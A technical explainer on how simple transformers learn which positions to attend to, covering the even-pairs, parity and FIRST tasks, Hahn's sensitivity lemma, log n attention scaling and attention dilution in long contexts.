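| First letter, same as the last | 174 |
| First letter, different from the last | −176 |
| Letter at position 2 | 0.301 |
| Letter at position 3 | 0.299 |
| Last letter itself | 0.598 |

Whether the first letter matches the last affects the first letter's attention score by far more than any other score has changed. Position 2 scores higher than position 3 only because it occurs in more training strings, and the gap is about a hundred thousand times smaller than the rise in a matching first letter's score.

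The last token matters because it supplies the query, which determines which attention scores apply to all the other letters. When the last letter is "a", for example, the model uses the attention scores that an initial "a" or "b" has in strings ending in "a". The last token's influence doesn't come from a large attention weight. Its own attention score has hardly changed, so it still has about a quarter of the weight in a four-letter string, as it did at the start, and its token score is close to zero.

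Suppose instead that the query came from an artificial token that is the same in every string. A letter's attention score would then depend only on the letter and its position. The denominator of softmax is always positive, so the sign of the output is the sign of $\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\lambda}g_\ell$. Each term would depend on a single letter, so the sums for "aa" and "bb" would again have the same total as the sums for "ab" and "ba", and no choice of weights could give all four strings the right label. In a model with a single attention layer like this one, one of the two letters has to be in the query.

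After three steps the model still classifies every string as positive. The attention scores have to be divided by $\lambda$ before softmax, so with $\lambda=36$ the weight of the first token in a four-letter string differs in the right direction between matching and non-matching ends, but only by about two millionths.

Han and Ghoshdastidar tested how the two layers depend on each other by training the same model on all 2,046 strings of up to ten letters. They tried several orders of training from random starting weights:

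| Training schedule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.51 |
| Output only | 0.50 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.50 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 0.50 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 |
| Both layers together | 1.00 |

Output training alone fails, as the addition argument predicts. The token scores above also suggest why one output step followed by one attention step isn't enough. From a zero start, the output step gives position 1 a positive token score and leaves all the others at zero, so no weighted average of the scores can be negative, however well the attention compares the two letters. The model needs further output training to give the later positions negative scores. With that last phase, it also reached full accuracy from a zero start.

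In joint training, the output layer grew faster than attention for only a very short time, and attention then grew just as fast. The delay was much shorter than on Han and Ghoshdastidar's task of detecting one symbol.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues extends this pattern from the first steps to the whole early phase of training. Write $g_\ell$ for the token score at position $\ell$ after $t$ steps. For a given last letter, write $s_1^{=}$ for the attention score of a first letter that matches it, $s_1^{\neq}$ for that of a first letter that doesn't, and $s_\ell$ for that of a letter at a later position. For the token scores, the theorem states

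$$g_1=\Theta(\eta t),\qquad g_\ell=-\Theta(\eta^2t^2)\ \ (\ell\ge2),\qquad g_2-g_\ell\le-\Omega(\eta^2t^2)\ \ (\ell\ge3),$$

and for the attention scores

$$s_1^{=}-s_\ell\ge\Omega(\eta^2t^2)\ \ (\ell\ge2),\qquad s_\ell-s_1^{\neq}\ge\Omega(\eta^2t^2)\ \ (\ell\ge2),\qquad s_2-s_\ell\ge\Omega(\eta^4t)\ \ (\ell\ge3).$$

$\Theta(x)$ means a quantity between two positive constant multiples of $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ means a quantity that is at least a positive constant multiple of $x$.

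The token score of the first position grows in proportion to the number of steps. The token scores of all later positions become negative, slowly at first and then faster, and position 2's score falls the most. The first letter gets the highest attention score in the string if it matches the last letter, and the lowest if it doesn't. Among the remaining letters, position 2 gets the most attention.

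The proof works out the first few steps explicitly, much as above, and then shows by induction that each later gradient step preserves the inequalities. The main difficulty is that each table changes the other's gradient. Huang and colleagues handle this by requiring $\lambda$ to be large, at least a constant multiple of $L_{\max}^2$. This keeps the attention weights close to equal during the early phase, even as the attention scores separate, and keeps the approximation for small outputs accurate.

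The guarantee covers only the early phase of training, which lasts on the order of $1/(\eta L_{\max})$ steps. With $\eta=0.1$ and a maximum length of 6, that expression is only 1.7, and the theorem doesn't give the constant in front of it. A smaller step size allows more steps but not more progress, because the scores depend mainly on the product $\eta t$. The theorem therefore establishes the direction in which the scores separate, but the predictions become correct in the later phase of training.

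The claim about attention to position 2 also needs an exception for the last letter. Every string that ends in "a" contains the key "a at the last position", but only half of these strings have an "a" at position 2. The last letter's own attention score therefore gets contributions from twice as many strings. In the four-letter example, it is 0.598 millionths, compared with 0.301 for position 2. Position 2 has a higher score than only the other middle letters. This doesn't affect the comparison between the first letter and the last, which depends on the much larger changes in $s_1^{=}$ and $s_1^{\neq}$.

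The token scores at the later positions first turn negative in step 2, because every output is too high. Huang and colleagues explain the negative scores slightly differently. They argue that when the ends don't match, attention shifts away from the first token, so the output depends more on the later ones, and their token scores have to fall to make it negative. This shift adds to the fall afterwards, but it can't start it, because all the attention weights are still equal in step 2.

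### How often a position occurs in training

In even pairs, position 2 differs from position 3 only because some strings contain position 2 but end before position 3. Real training data has a similar imbalance. *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (2023) examined standard datasets for labelling names and parts of speech and found that only a small proportion of examples were longer than 50 words. Training on these datasets therefore covers early positions far more often than late ones. The paper also examined where in a sentence each kind of label tends to occur, which is a separate source of bias because it would remain even if all the sentences had the same length.

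Cutting off long texts can have the same effect. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) discusses models that turn a whole passage into one vector. Their training texts must fit into a fixed-length window, and texts that are too long usually have their ends cut off. Early positions therefore hold real text at least as often as later ones. The paper proposes that this makes early positions more important to the model, assuming that a position's importance depends on how often it contributes to training updates.

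For models with relative positional encodings, the relevant count is how often each distance between tokens occurs. In a window of 2,048 tokens where each token attends to itself and earlier ones, there are 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) points out this imbalance and adds that many documents are shorter than the window, which makes long distances even rarer. In SlimPajama, a large collection of text for training language models, frequency fell steeply as distance grew.

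These counts show that some positions get more training than others, but not whether the extra training will raise or lower their token scores. In the even pairs classifier, the extra training at position 2 made its token score more negative because the outputs were mostly too high at the time. If they had been too low, the same extra training would have made the score more positive.

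## What does the finished classifier look like, and does the favoured position follow the task?

At the end of the early phase, the even pairs classifier may still classify every string as positive, but the first letter already has more weight than the letter at position 2 if the ends of the string match, and less if they don't. Huang and colleagues show that an output layer can turn this difference into correct answers, and they refer to the training that follows as phase 2.

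### Why a small difference in attention is enough

Take an output layer that gives both letters a token score of +1 at position 1, −1 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else. Proposition 4.3 states that this layer classifies every string correctly. The proof takes three lines:

1. In a string of two or more letters, the output is $T=\alpha_1-\alpha_2$.
2. If the ends match, the first letter has a higher attention score than position 2, so $\alpha_1>\alpha_2$ and $T>0$.
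3. If the ends differ, the first letter has a lower attention score than position 2, so $\alpha_1<\alpha_2$ and $T<0$.

The output for one-letter strings is 1, which is also correct. A set of vectors is linearly separable when some linear output layer can classify them all correctly. The vectors that attention produces for even pairs are not linearly separable while all the weights are equal, by the addition argument for "aa", "bb", "ab" and "ba".

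Position 2 has this role because it is the only position after the first that every string of two or more letters contains. If the −1 were at position 3, the output for "ab" would be $\alpha_1$, which is positive and therefore wrong. The proof doesn't require position 2 to receive more attention than the other middle letters.

It also doesn't need a large difference in weights. After the three training steps worked out earlier, with $\lambda=36$, this layer outputs only about 0.0000012 for a four-letter string if the ends match and −0.0000012 if they don't. The signs are right, but the token scores would have to be more than 800,000 times larger to give outputs of 1 and −1.

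### Phase 2: growing towards the maximum margin

Many output layers separate the two classes, and training has to end up near one of them. Suppose the strings have only one or two letters, and the first letter of a two-letter string gets 3/4 of the attention if the letters match and 1/4 if they don't. If the two letters have token scores $g_1$ and $g_2$, the output is $\tfrac34g_1+\tfrac14g_2$ when they match and $\tfrac14g_1+\tfrac34g_2$ when they differ. The smallest scores that make the first output at least 1 and the second at most −1 are $g_1=2$ and $g_2=-2$.

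This solution is the maximum-margin separator, which in general is the shortest weight vector $u^*$ for which $yT\ge1$ on every string. Among weight vectors of the same length, the one in the direction of $u^*$ has the largest minimum value of $yT$. The separator must be longer when the attention weights are closer together. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 3/4 and 1/4, the token scores would have to be 10 and −10.

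The logistic loss pushes the output layer in this direction because it never reaches zero. Once all the answers are right, a string's loss is roughly $e^{-yT}$, so the strings with the smallest $yT$ dominate the gradient. Growth also slows sharply. If there were only one string, its output $z$ would rise by about $\eta e^{-z}$ per step, giving $z\approx\log(\eta t)$ and a loss of about $1/(\eta t)$. Raising the output from 5 to 10 would take about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

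*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits the general result for gradient descent on separable data to a 2018 paper by Soudry and colleagues. It adds that the optimizer Adam also favours a maximum margin, but with a limit on the largest single weight instead of on the length of the whole vector. A model trained with Adam may therefore learn different token scores, even with the same attention.

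Huang and colleagues apply this idea to even pairs in Theorem 4.4. They state that attention changes little in phase 2, while the output weight vector grows at least logarithmically in length and its direction gets close to that of $u^*$. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is at least $1-1/(72\|u^*\|^2)$, or 0.999 in the two-letter example.

The paper gives two different rates for the fall in the loss. The abstract has $O(1/t)$, but Theorem 4.5 has only

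$$\mathcal L_t=O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}\|u^*\|^2}{\eta\sqrt t}\right).$$

The slower rate comes from two constants in the proof. The proof shows that every $yT$ is at least 5/6 of $\|u_t\|/\|u^*\|$, and that $\|u_t\|$ is at least roughly 3/5 of $\|u^*\|\log t$. Combining these bounds gives $yT\ge\tfrac12\log t$, and $e^{-\frac12\log t}$ is $1/\sqrt t$. The proof doesn't establish the rate in the abstract, though that rate matches the one-string calculation.

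A more serious problem concerns $\lambda$, the constant that divides the attention scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the loss as small as desired. This treats $\|u^*\|$ as fixed, but a larger $\lambda$ makes the attention weights more equal, and the separator has to be longer to compensate. Doubling $\lambda$ roughly doubles $\|u^*\|$, so the top of the bound grows like $\lambda^2$. The theorem covers training only up to step

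$$\frac{(\lambda/2)^{2/3}}{\eta L_{\max}},$$

so $\sqrt t$ can grow only like $\lambda^{1/3}$, and the bound gets worse as $\lambda$ increases.

The estimates in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. For large $\lambda$, they imply that the outputs of a matching and a non-matching string of the same length differ by at most about 1 within the covered period, which would leave most of the loss in place. The alignment result has a similar gap, because its proof requires the output layer to become much longer than $u^*$, and the covered period appears too short for that. The separability argument is unaffected, but evidence that training finishes the task has to come from experiments.

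Attention also stays nearly frozen in the theorem partly because Huang and colleagues reduce the attention step size by hand, from $\eta\lambda$ to $\eta$, when phase 2 starts. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), by contrast, studies a minimal attention model in which attention keeps growing. The model is trained with squared error to find a matching token and copy from it. In a range of settings, the combined query and key matrix grew without limit while its direction approached a maximum-margin separator, so attention came ever closer to selecting a single token. The paper proves this for one setting under explicit assumptions.

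### What the experiments add

Huang and colleagues trained the even pairs classifier on strings of up to six letters, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$. They ended phase 1 at step 100, and the output layer began to grow logarithmically at about step 600. The loss fell rapidly towards zero. The token score rose at position 1 and fell at positions 2 and 3. The first letter gained attention in matching strings and lost it in the others.

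This is the predicted pattern, but the settings are far from those of the theory. For strings this short, the theorems require a $\lambda$ of order 36 and a phase 1 on the order of two steps, not 100. The formula for the last step they cover gives only about 11 with $\lambda=36$, and less than two with $\lambda=2$. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern lasts far beyond the proven period, but it doesn't test the theorems under the conditions they assume.

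The change of step size matters little here. With $\lambda=2$ it only reduces the attention step from 0.2 to 0.1, and a run with a constant step size had the same two phases. Runs with $\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=18$ also behaved similarly. Huang and colleagues also report two phases in a small four-layer language model trained on Shakespeare, but this does not show which positions that model favours.

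The even pairs runs by Han and Ghoshdastidar test more directly how the attention and output layers divide the task. In their successful three-phase schedule, attention stayed fixed in the last phase while the output layer trained for 2,500 steps. A single attention step had therefore made the classes separable, and the output layer could then learn to separate them, as Proposition 4.3 suggests.

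The final loss was 0.08, compared with 0.01 when both layers trained together. If the classifier were equally confident on every string, these losses would correspond to outputs of about 2.5 and 4.6. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained and tested on the same strings, so they tested whether training can fit the rule, not whether the classifier can handle new strings.

In joint training, attention reached its final level before the output layer did. Han and Ghoshdastidar measured attention by how accurately the best linear classifier could separate the vectors it produced. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the classes are separable, however small the margin, so the attention weights may well have kept changing after that point.

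### Parity moves the comparison to another position

The even pairs task always involves the first letter, so it can't show whether attention favours the first position regardless of the task. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of b's, can show this when the model solves it by writing intermediate results, a method known as chain of thought. A one-layer transformer can't solve parity in a single pass for strings of every length, but it can solve it through a series of comparisons.

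Let $L_0$ be the length of the original string and $L$ its current length, including any letters the model has added. Each step compares the last letter with the letter at position $L-L_0+1$, and adds "a" if they are the same and "b" if they differ. For "abb", where $L_0=3$, the steps are:

| Current string | Length | Position compared with the last | The two letters | Letter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
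| abb | 3 | 1 | a and b | b |
| abbb | 4 | 2 | b and b | a |

The final "a" correctly indicates that the number of b's is even. The last letter is a running tally of whether that number is even ("a") or odd ("b"). Comparing it with an "a" leaves it unchanged, and comparing it with a "b" reverses it. By the end, the tally includes every letter of the original string once.

During training, Huang and colleagues label each string of length $L_0$ or more by the comparison for its length. Shorter strings keep the even pairs labels that get training started. Attention has separate scores for each length, so it can learn a different comparison for each.

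Theorem 5.1 describes the early phase. The token scores develop as before, positive at position 1 and negative elsewhere. Attention now singles out the position named by the task. Write $m=L-L_0+1$ for that position, $s_m^{\neq}$ for the attention score of a letter there that differs from the last letter, and $s_m^{=}$ for one that matches it. In strings longer than $L_0$,

$$s_m^{\neq}-s_\ell\ge\Omega(\eta^2t^2),\qquad s_\ell-s_m^{=}\ge\Omega(\eta^2t^2)\qquad(\ell\ne m).$$

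The second inequality in the printed theorem has the wrong letter, which makes it contradict the first. The version above follows the lemma in the appendix.

The direction is the reverse of even pairs, where a matching first letter gains attention. This follows from the gradient formula. The token score at position $m$ is below the current output, so more attention to it lowers the output, which helps when the letters differ and the label is −1. For the string "abbb", with $\eta=0.1$, the first change in attention raises the score of an "a" at position 2 by about 20 millionths and lowers the score of a "b" by the same amount. The first letter's score hardly changes, because at this length it matches the last letter equally often under both labels.

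The embeddings, the model and the starting weights are the same as in even pairs, so the change in the label rule causes attention to single out a different position. But the output layer still favours position 1, because the training set still includes one-letter strings.

Huang and colleagues also tried the method on original strings of four letters, and the loss again fell rapidly. They describe a second method that needs no further training. It uses the finished even pairs classifier and removes the first letter after each comparison. "abb" gives "b", so the next input is "bbb", which gives "a". Attention still compares the first and last letters, but the letters in those positions change as the string shifts.

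Other work trains transformers to solve parity without writing the intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) arranges the calculation as a tree in which each node combines two earlier results. Training proceeds one layer at a time, and the paper proves that attention in each layer concentrates on the correct two inputs of every node at its level. In an experiment in *Learning through Internalization* (2026), only 9 of 20 input positions mattered. As training removed the written steps one by one, attention concentrated on those positions, wherever they were.

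### Other ways of marking the relevant position

In parity, the length of the string determines which positions the model must attend to. The input can also list the positions explicitly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, studied a task in which the query lists $q$ of the $N$ positions in a sequence and the model must return the average of the tokens at those positions. They proved that the loss converges to zero when each position has its own encoding, all weights start at zero, and both layers train together with the same step size.

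At every step, each listed position has the attention weight

$$\frac{1}{q+(N-q)e^{-C}},$$

where $C$ is a single number that training increases. With 200 tokens and 3 listed positions, the weight is 0.005 at $C=0$, 0.231 at $C=5$ and 0.332 at $C=10$, close to the ideal of 1/3. No position gains an advantage of its own, because every set of three positions is equally likely in training. The model learns to attend wherever the query points. The proof assumes random Gaussian tokens and an unlimited supply of training data.

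In ordinary text, no query lists the positions, so the model has to learn them from regularities in the data. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generated sequences in which most tokens depend on the token at one earlier position, called the parent. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking a token to its parent differ between sequences. To predict the next token, a two-layer transformer has to learn the parent positions and estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

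The first layer provably learns to attend from each position to its parent. The gradient for each pair of positions measures their mutual information, or how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. Information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies, so a token shares more information with its parent than with a more distant ancestor. The gradient is therefore largest for pairs of a token and its parent.

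If each token depends on the one before it, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. In an experiment with 20 positions, the tokens instead came in pairs, and the second token of each pair depended on the first. The first layer's table of position scores converged to exactly these pairs. The same architecture can learn different position preferences, depending on where the useful information usually is.

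A fixed preference is of little use when the relevant position changes unpredictably. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where one token determines the answer and can be anywhere in the input. One hidden direction in the token's vector marks it as relevant, and a second determines the answer. With ten equally likely positions, no noise and tokens of equal average size, the best linear predictor with fixed weights for each position has an error of 0.47, compared with 0.50 for always predicting zero.

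An attention-based model can learn both the direction for finding the token by its content and the direction for the answer. Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns both from almost every starting point in a restricted set, for a model that replaces softmax with a simpler function. In their experiments, training also succeeded from ordinary random starts, as long as they gradually reduced the sharpness of attention. The direction for the answer settled much sooner than the one for finding the token. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained a softmax version on ten-token inputs and got an error of 0.48 from the output layer alone and 0.01 from both layers.

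## Does attention to one end of the input survive when inputs get longer?

The even pairs classifier learns each string length separately, but most transformers apply the same query and key maps at every length. If such a transformer learns on short inputs to favour the first token, that token shares the attention with many more tokens on long inputs.

The language FIRST is a very simple test of whether attention to one end of the input survives when inputs get longer. It contains all strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 1, so a classifier needs to read only the first symbol, however long the string is.

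### A limit on what one symbol can change

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a single symbol has little effect on a transformer's output when the input is long. Changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the final vector at the readout position by at most a constant divided by $n$, or $O(1/n)$. The lemma assumes softmax attention, a fixed number of layers, fixed parameters, and Lipschitz-continuous functions at each position, meaning that their output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in their input.

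The proof starts from the attention scores. With fixed parameters they all lie between some $-A$ and $A$, so no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\le\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

In the first layer, changing the symbol therefore moves the average at any other position by only about $1/n$. In the next layer, the changed token's own vector may differ a lot, because the residual connection preserves its symbol, but its attention weight is again of order $1/n$. The other vectors have each moved by about $1/n$, so their average has also moved by about $1/n$. The same argument applies to every later layer, with a larger constant each time.

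The lemma doesn't cover the token at the readout position, whose vector reaches the output at full strength through the residual connection. A model whose output is read from the last token can therefore respond fully to that token at any input length, but not to the first.

Hahn concluded that on parity, where every symbol matters, a transformer's loss must approach that of guessing as strings get longer. The result applies in the limit of very long inputs, and Hahn cautioned that it need not restrict practical models. If scores range from −5 to 5, the constant $e^{2A}$ in the bound on the weight is about 22,000, so the bound doesn't restrict the weight for inputs with fewer tokens than that.

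### Always right, but less and less confident

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that recognises FIRST at every length. It reads its answer from a CLS token in front of the string. The first layer marks whether the token at position 1 is a 1. In the second layer, the CLS token gives position 1 an attention score of $c$ and every other token, including itself, a score of 0. The value at position 1 is +½ if the symbol is 1 and −½ if it is 0, and all other values are exactly zero. With $n$ tokens, counting the CLS token, the output is

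$$s=\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1}\times\left(\pm\tfrac12\right).$$

For $c=5$ this gives:

| Symbols in the string | $n$ | Weight on the first symbol | Size of the output | Probability of the right answer | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.468 | 0.615 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.60 | 0.299 | 0.574 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.516 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.502 | 0.99 |

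Accuracy stays perfect because it depends only on the sign of the output. The first symbol determines that sign, since its weight is always positive and every other token contributes zero. But the output shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, so the probability approaches one half and the loss approaches 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. A larger $c$ only delays this. With $c=10$, the first symbol's weight is 0.96 at $n=1{,}001$ but 0.02 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

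Chiang and Cholak also constructed a transformer that gets parity right at every length. For even $n$ its output has size $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, which is about 0.000002 at $n=1{,}000$.

### Layer normalisation can restore the confidence

Transformers usually rescale their vectors between steps, an operation called layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)+\epsilon}} .$$

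The mean and variance are computed over the vector's own entries. Trainable factors usually follow, but they don't matter here. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Chiang and Cholak add a layer that turns the output $s$ into the vector $(s,-s,0,\dots,0)$ before normalising it. If the vector has $d$ entries, its variance is $2s^2/d$. With $\epsilon=0$, the first entry becomes $\sqrt{d/2}$ or $-\sqrt{d/2}$, however small $s$ was. With 16 entries, its magnitude is 2.83 whether the string has ten symbols or ten million. The final output weight can then make the loss as low as desired. The function jumps from −2.83 to 2.83 as $s$ crosses zero, so it isn't Lipschitz-continuous and Hahn's lemma doesn't apply.

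In practice $\epsilon$ is never zero, so the lemma applies again. With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and $c=5$, the first entry stays above 2 until $n$ reaches about 8,100, where the variance equals $\epsilon$. By $n=100{,}001$ the entry has fallen to 0.23. The parity output of 0.000002 is far too small to benefit even at $n=1{,}000$. When Chiang and Cholak ran both constructions with a positive $\epsilon$, the loss was lower than before but still rose towards 1 bit.

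### Trained classifiers also make mistakes

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on FIRST from random weights, using layer normalisation and the same number of layers and heads as in their construction. They trained on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested on strings of 1,000. Test accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, was below 100%, and after training on ten-symbol strings it was barely better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less attention weight the first symbol of the test strings received.

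The hand-built model tolerates a low weight because all the other values are exactly zero, which gradient descent is unlikely to achieve from random embeddings. To see what might go wrong, Chiang and Cholak consider a one-layer model in which every 1 has a value of +½, wherever it stands, and every 0 and the CLS token have −½. The first symbol still has the attention score $c$ and all other tokens 0. If the string contains $k$ ones, the output is

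$$s=\frac{e^{c}-1}{e^{c}+n-1}\left(\pm\tfrac12\right)+\frac{1}{e^{c}+n-1}\left(k-\tfrac n2\right).$$

The second term adds up contributions from all the tokens, and in a long string these can outweigh the first symbol. The worst case is a 1 followed only by 0s, which the model gets right only if $c>\log(n-1)$. With $c=5$, it fails on such strings once they reach 149 symbols.

Training on short strings does little to raise $c$ beyond what those strings require. The smallest $c$ that classifies every ten-symbol string correctly is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. With that value, the one-layer model would classify only about 62% of random 1,000-symbol strings correctly. With the smallest value that works for every 30-symbol string, it would classify about 83% of them correctly. The trained transformers were more complicated than this model, but their poor result after training on ten-symbol strings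 is consistent with the calculation. Layer normalisation can't repair such errors, because it amplifies the output without changing its sign.

### Multiplying the scores by log *n*

The remedy Chiang and Cholak propose is to multiply every attention score by $\log n$. The first symbol's score becomes $c\log n$, and since $e^{c\log n}=n^c$, its weight is

$$\frac{n^{c}}{n^{c}+n-1}.$$

The number of competing tokens grows in proportion to $n$, so as $n$ increases, the weight tends to 1 if $c > 1$, to one half if $c = 1$, and to 0 if $c < 1$.

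| $n$ | Score fixed at 5 | Score 0.5 log *n* | Score log *n* | Score 1.5 log *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 1,001 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 100,001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

In the one-layer model, scaling changes the condition for getting every string right from $c>\log(n-1)$ to $n^c>n-1$, which $c=1$ meets at every length. A $c$ learned from short strings is then nearly large enough for long ones, because going from 10 to 1,000 symbols raises the required $c$ only from 0.96 to just under 1. Without scaling, it would rise from 2.3 to 6.9.

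With scaled scores, the classifiers reached perfect accuracy on the 1,000-symbol strings, whichever of the four lengths they were trained on. Chiang and Cholak also tested scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, scaling made no significant difference.

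### Why parity remains harder than FIRST

Although Hahn's lemma applies equally to FIRST and parity, transformers easily learn FIRST on the lengths they train on, whereas Chiang and Cholak could not get theirs to learn parity with any settings they tried. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced the difference to average sensitivity, which is the number of the $n$ possible single-symbol changes that flip the label, averaged over all strings. Average sensitivity is 1 for FIRST, 2 for even pairs and $n$ for parity.

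Their Theorem 6 connects sensitivity to the stability of the trained weights. Suppose a transformer outputs +1 or −1, and we shift its parameters slightly in a random direction. For long inputs, the mean squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, minus a term that is negligible in wide models. This lower bound is 1 for parity, however small the shift, but for FIRST it is $1/n$, which approaches zero as inputs get longer. A model that computes parity on long strings therefore sits in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss, which would be hard to find by gradient descent. According to Hahn and Rofin, scaling the attention scores by $\log n$ doesn't remove this obstacle, at least in the input layer.

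Transformers were trained on lengths from 4 to 30, ten times for each task and length. Among the runs that succeeded, the minima for parity became steadily sharper with length, while those for FIRST were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. When the model wrote out the running parity after each symbol, the minima stayed flat even at lengths around 300, because each step then depends on only a few symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity also grows with length in multiplication and in computing a median.

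The theory covers only encoders without a causal mask, and it describes the shape of the loss in the limit of long inputs, not the path that training takes. It still distinguishes a preference for one end of the input, which involves few symbols and can survive with suitable scaling, from a task that depends on every position, which is difficult for another reason.

### Dilution in language models

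*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax attention spreads out over long inputs whenever the attention scores stay within fixed limits, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of FIRST. The paper measures spread by entropy, which is $\log m$ when $m$ tokens share the weight equally, and shows that the ratio of entropy to $\log n$ approaches 1 as the input gets longer. To prevent this dilution, it recommends replacing softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Giving all the weight to the highest-scoring token would also work, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) notes that large transformers tend to train poorly that way. That paper instead sharpens softmax when the entropy is high.

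Even the very large weight that language models often give their first token would shrink in longer inputs if its score lead stayed the same. A lead of 8.3 gives the token half the weight among 4,096 tokens but only 6% among 65,536. Multiplying the scores by the ratio of the logarithms of the two lengths, here 4/3, would restore the weight to half.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports this dilution in a language model with ordinary attention. The model's mean attention entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K tokens to 7.07 at 64K. That is equivalent to going from an even split over about 85 tokens to one over about 1,200, so the spread grew faster than the input. Logarithmic scaling at inference time cut the rise in entropy by about half and largely restored the model's ability to retrieve facts at 32K.

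In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) had a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate score multiplier for every context length up to 1,024, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Nakanishi then trained models with the multiplier $s\log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. In these models, a token keeps most of the weight in long inputs if its score exceeds the others by more than $1/s$, which is the condition $c>1$ again. They could retrieve a seven-digit number from contexts about ten times as long as those in training, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Part of that gap may be because Nakanishi also changed a constant in the rotary encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which hurt the standard model even on short inputs. Introducing the multiplier during or after pretraining helped much less than using it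 from the start.

It is less clear whether $\log n$ is the right multiplier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that it is in a simplified model, where weaker scaling makes all tokens collapse towards one direction and stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself. But *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a multiplier that is a power of $n$ for tokens scattered randomly around the query, and *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) uses one that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

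Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the disagreement to differences in how many tokens score close to the top one. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens, including the top one, whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest. The critical multiplier is the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$ over all gaps $t$. In FIRST, every competitor scores exactly $c$ below the first symbol, so the critical multiplier is $\log n/c$. Other arrangements of scores give other rules. Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, predicted text best when the multiplier grew like $(\log n)^{2.5}$ at 16,384 tokens and $(\log n)^2$ at 32,768. A small GPT model learned multipliers that grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The theory takes the scores as given, so it doesn't predict which arrangement training will produce.

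Developers already use length-dependent scaling in released models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes applying it at inference time to models trained with 256K-token contexts, one of which Meta offers with a 10-million-token context. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports using it with YaRN, which adjusts the rotary encoding and also strengthens the scores, to extend the context of a family of models from 16,384 to 262,144 tokens. But more scaling isn't always better, as in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), where a four-billion-parameter model did better on 512K-token prompts without YaRN's extra strengthening of the scores.

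Dilution doesn't explain every failure on long inputs either. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) finds that in retrieval tasks, most of the loss that grows with length comes from statements that compete with the correct one, rather than from length itself. It also cites a study with contrary evidence, in which researchers masked every distracting token but kept the positions of the rest, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so dilution can't explain that drop, though the distance between the remaining tokens might.

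## Why do classifiers read their answer from the first or the last token?

A transformer produces one vector per token, but a classifier predicts from a single vector. Chiang and Cholak's models for FIRST take it from a CLS token in front of the string, and the even pairs classifier takes it from the last letter. A third option, mean pooling, averages the vectors of all tokens. The attention mask determines which of these options can work, and the choice affects which parts of the model get a training signal.

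### What the mask allows

Without a causal mask, a classifier could read its answer from any position. A CLS token is convenient because it is in the same place in every input and has no content of its own to preserve.

Under a causal mask, only the last token can attend to every token. A CLS token at the start can attend only to itself, so in each layer its vector is the same for every input, and a classifier that reads from it always gives the same answer. Training can't fix this, because the derivative of an attention score is $\alpha_k(g_k-T)$, and with only one token to attend to, $g_k$ equals $T$ and the derivative is zero.

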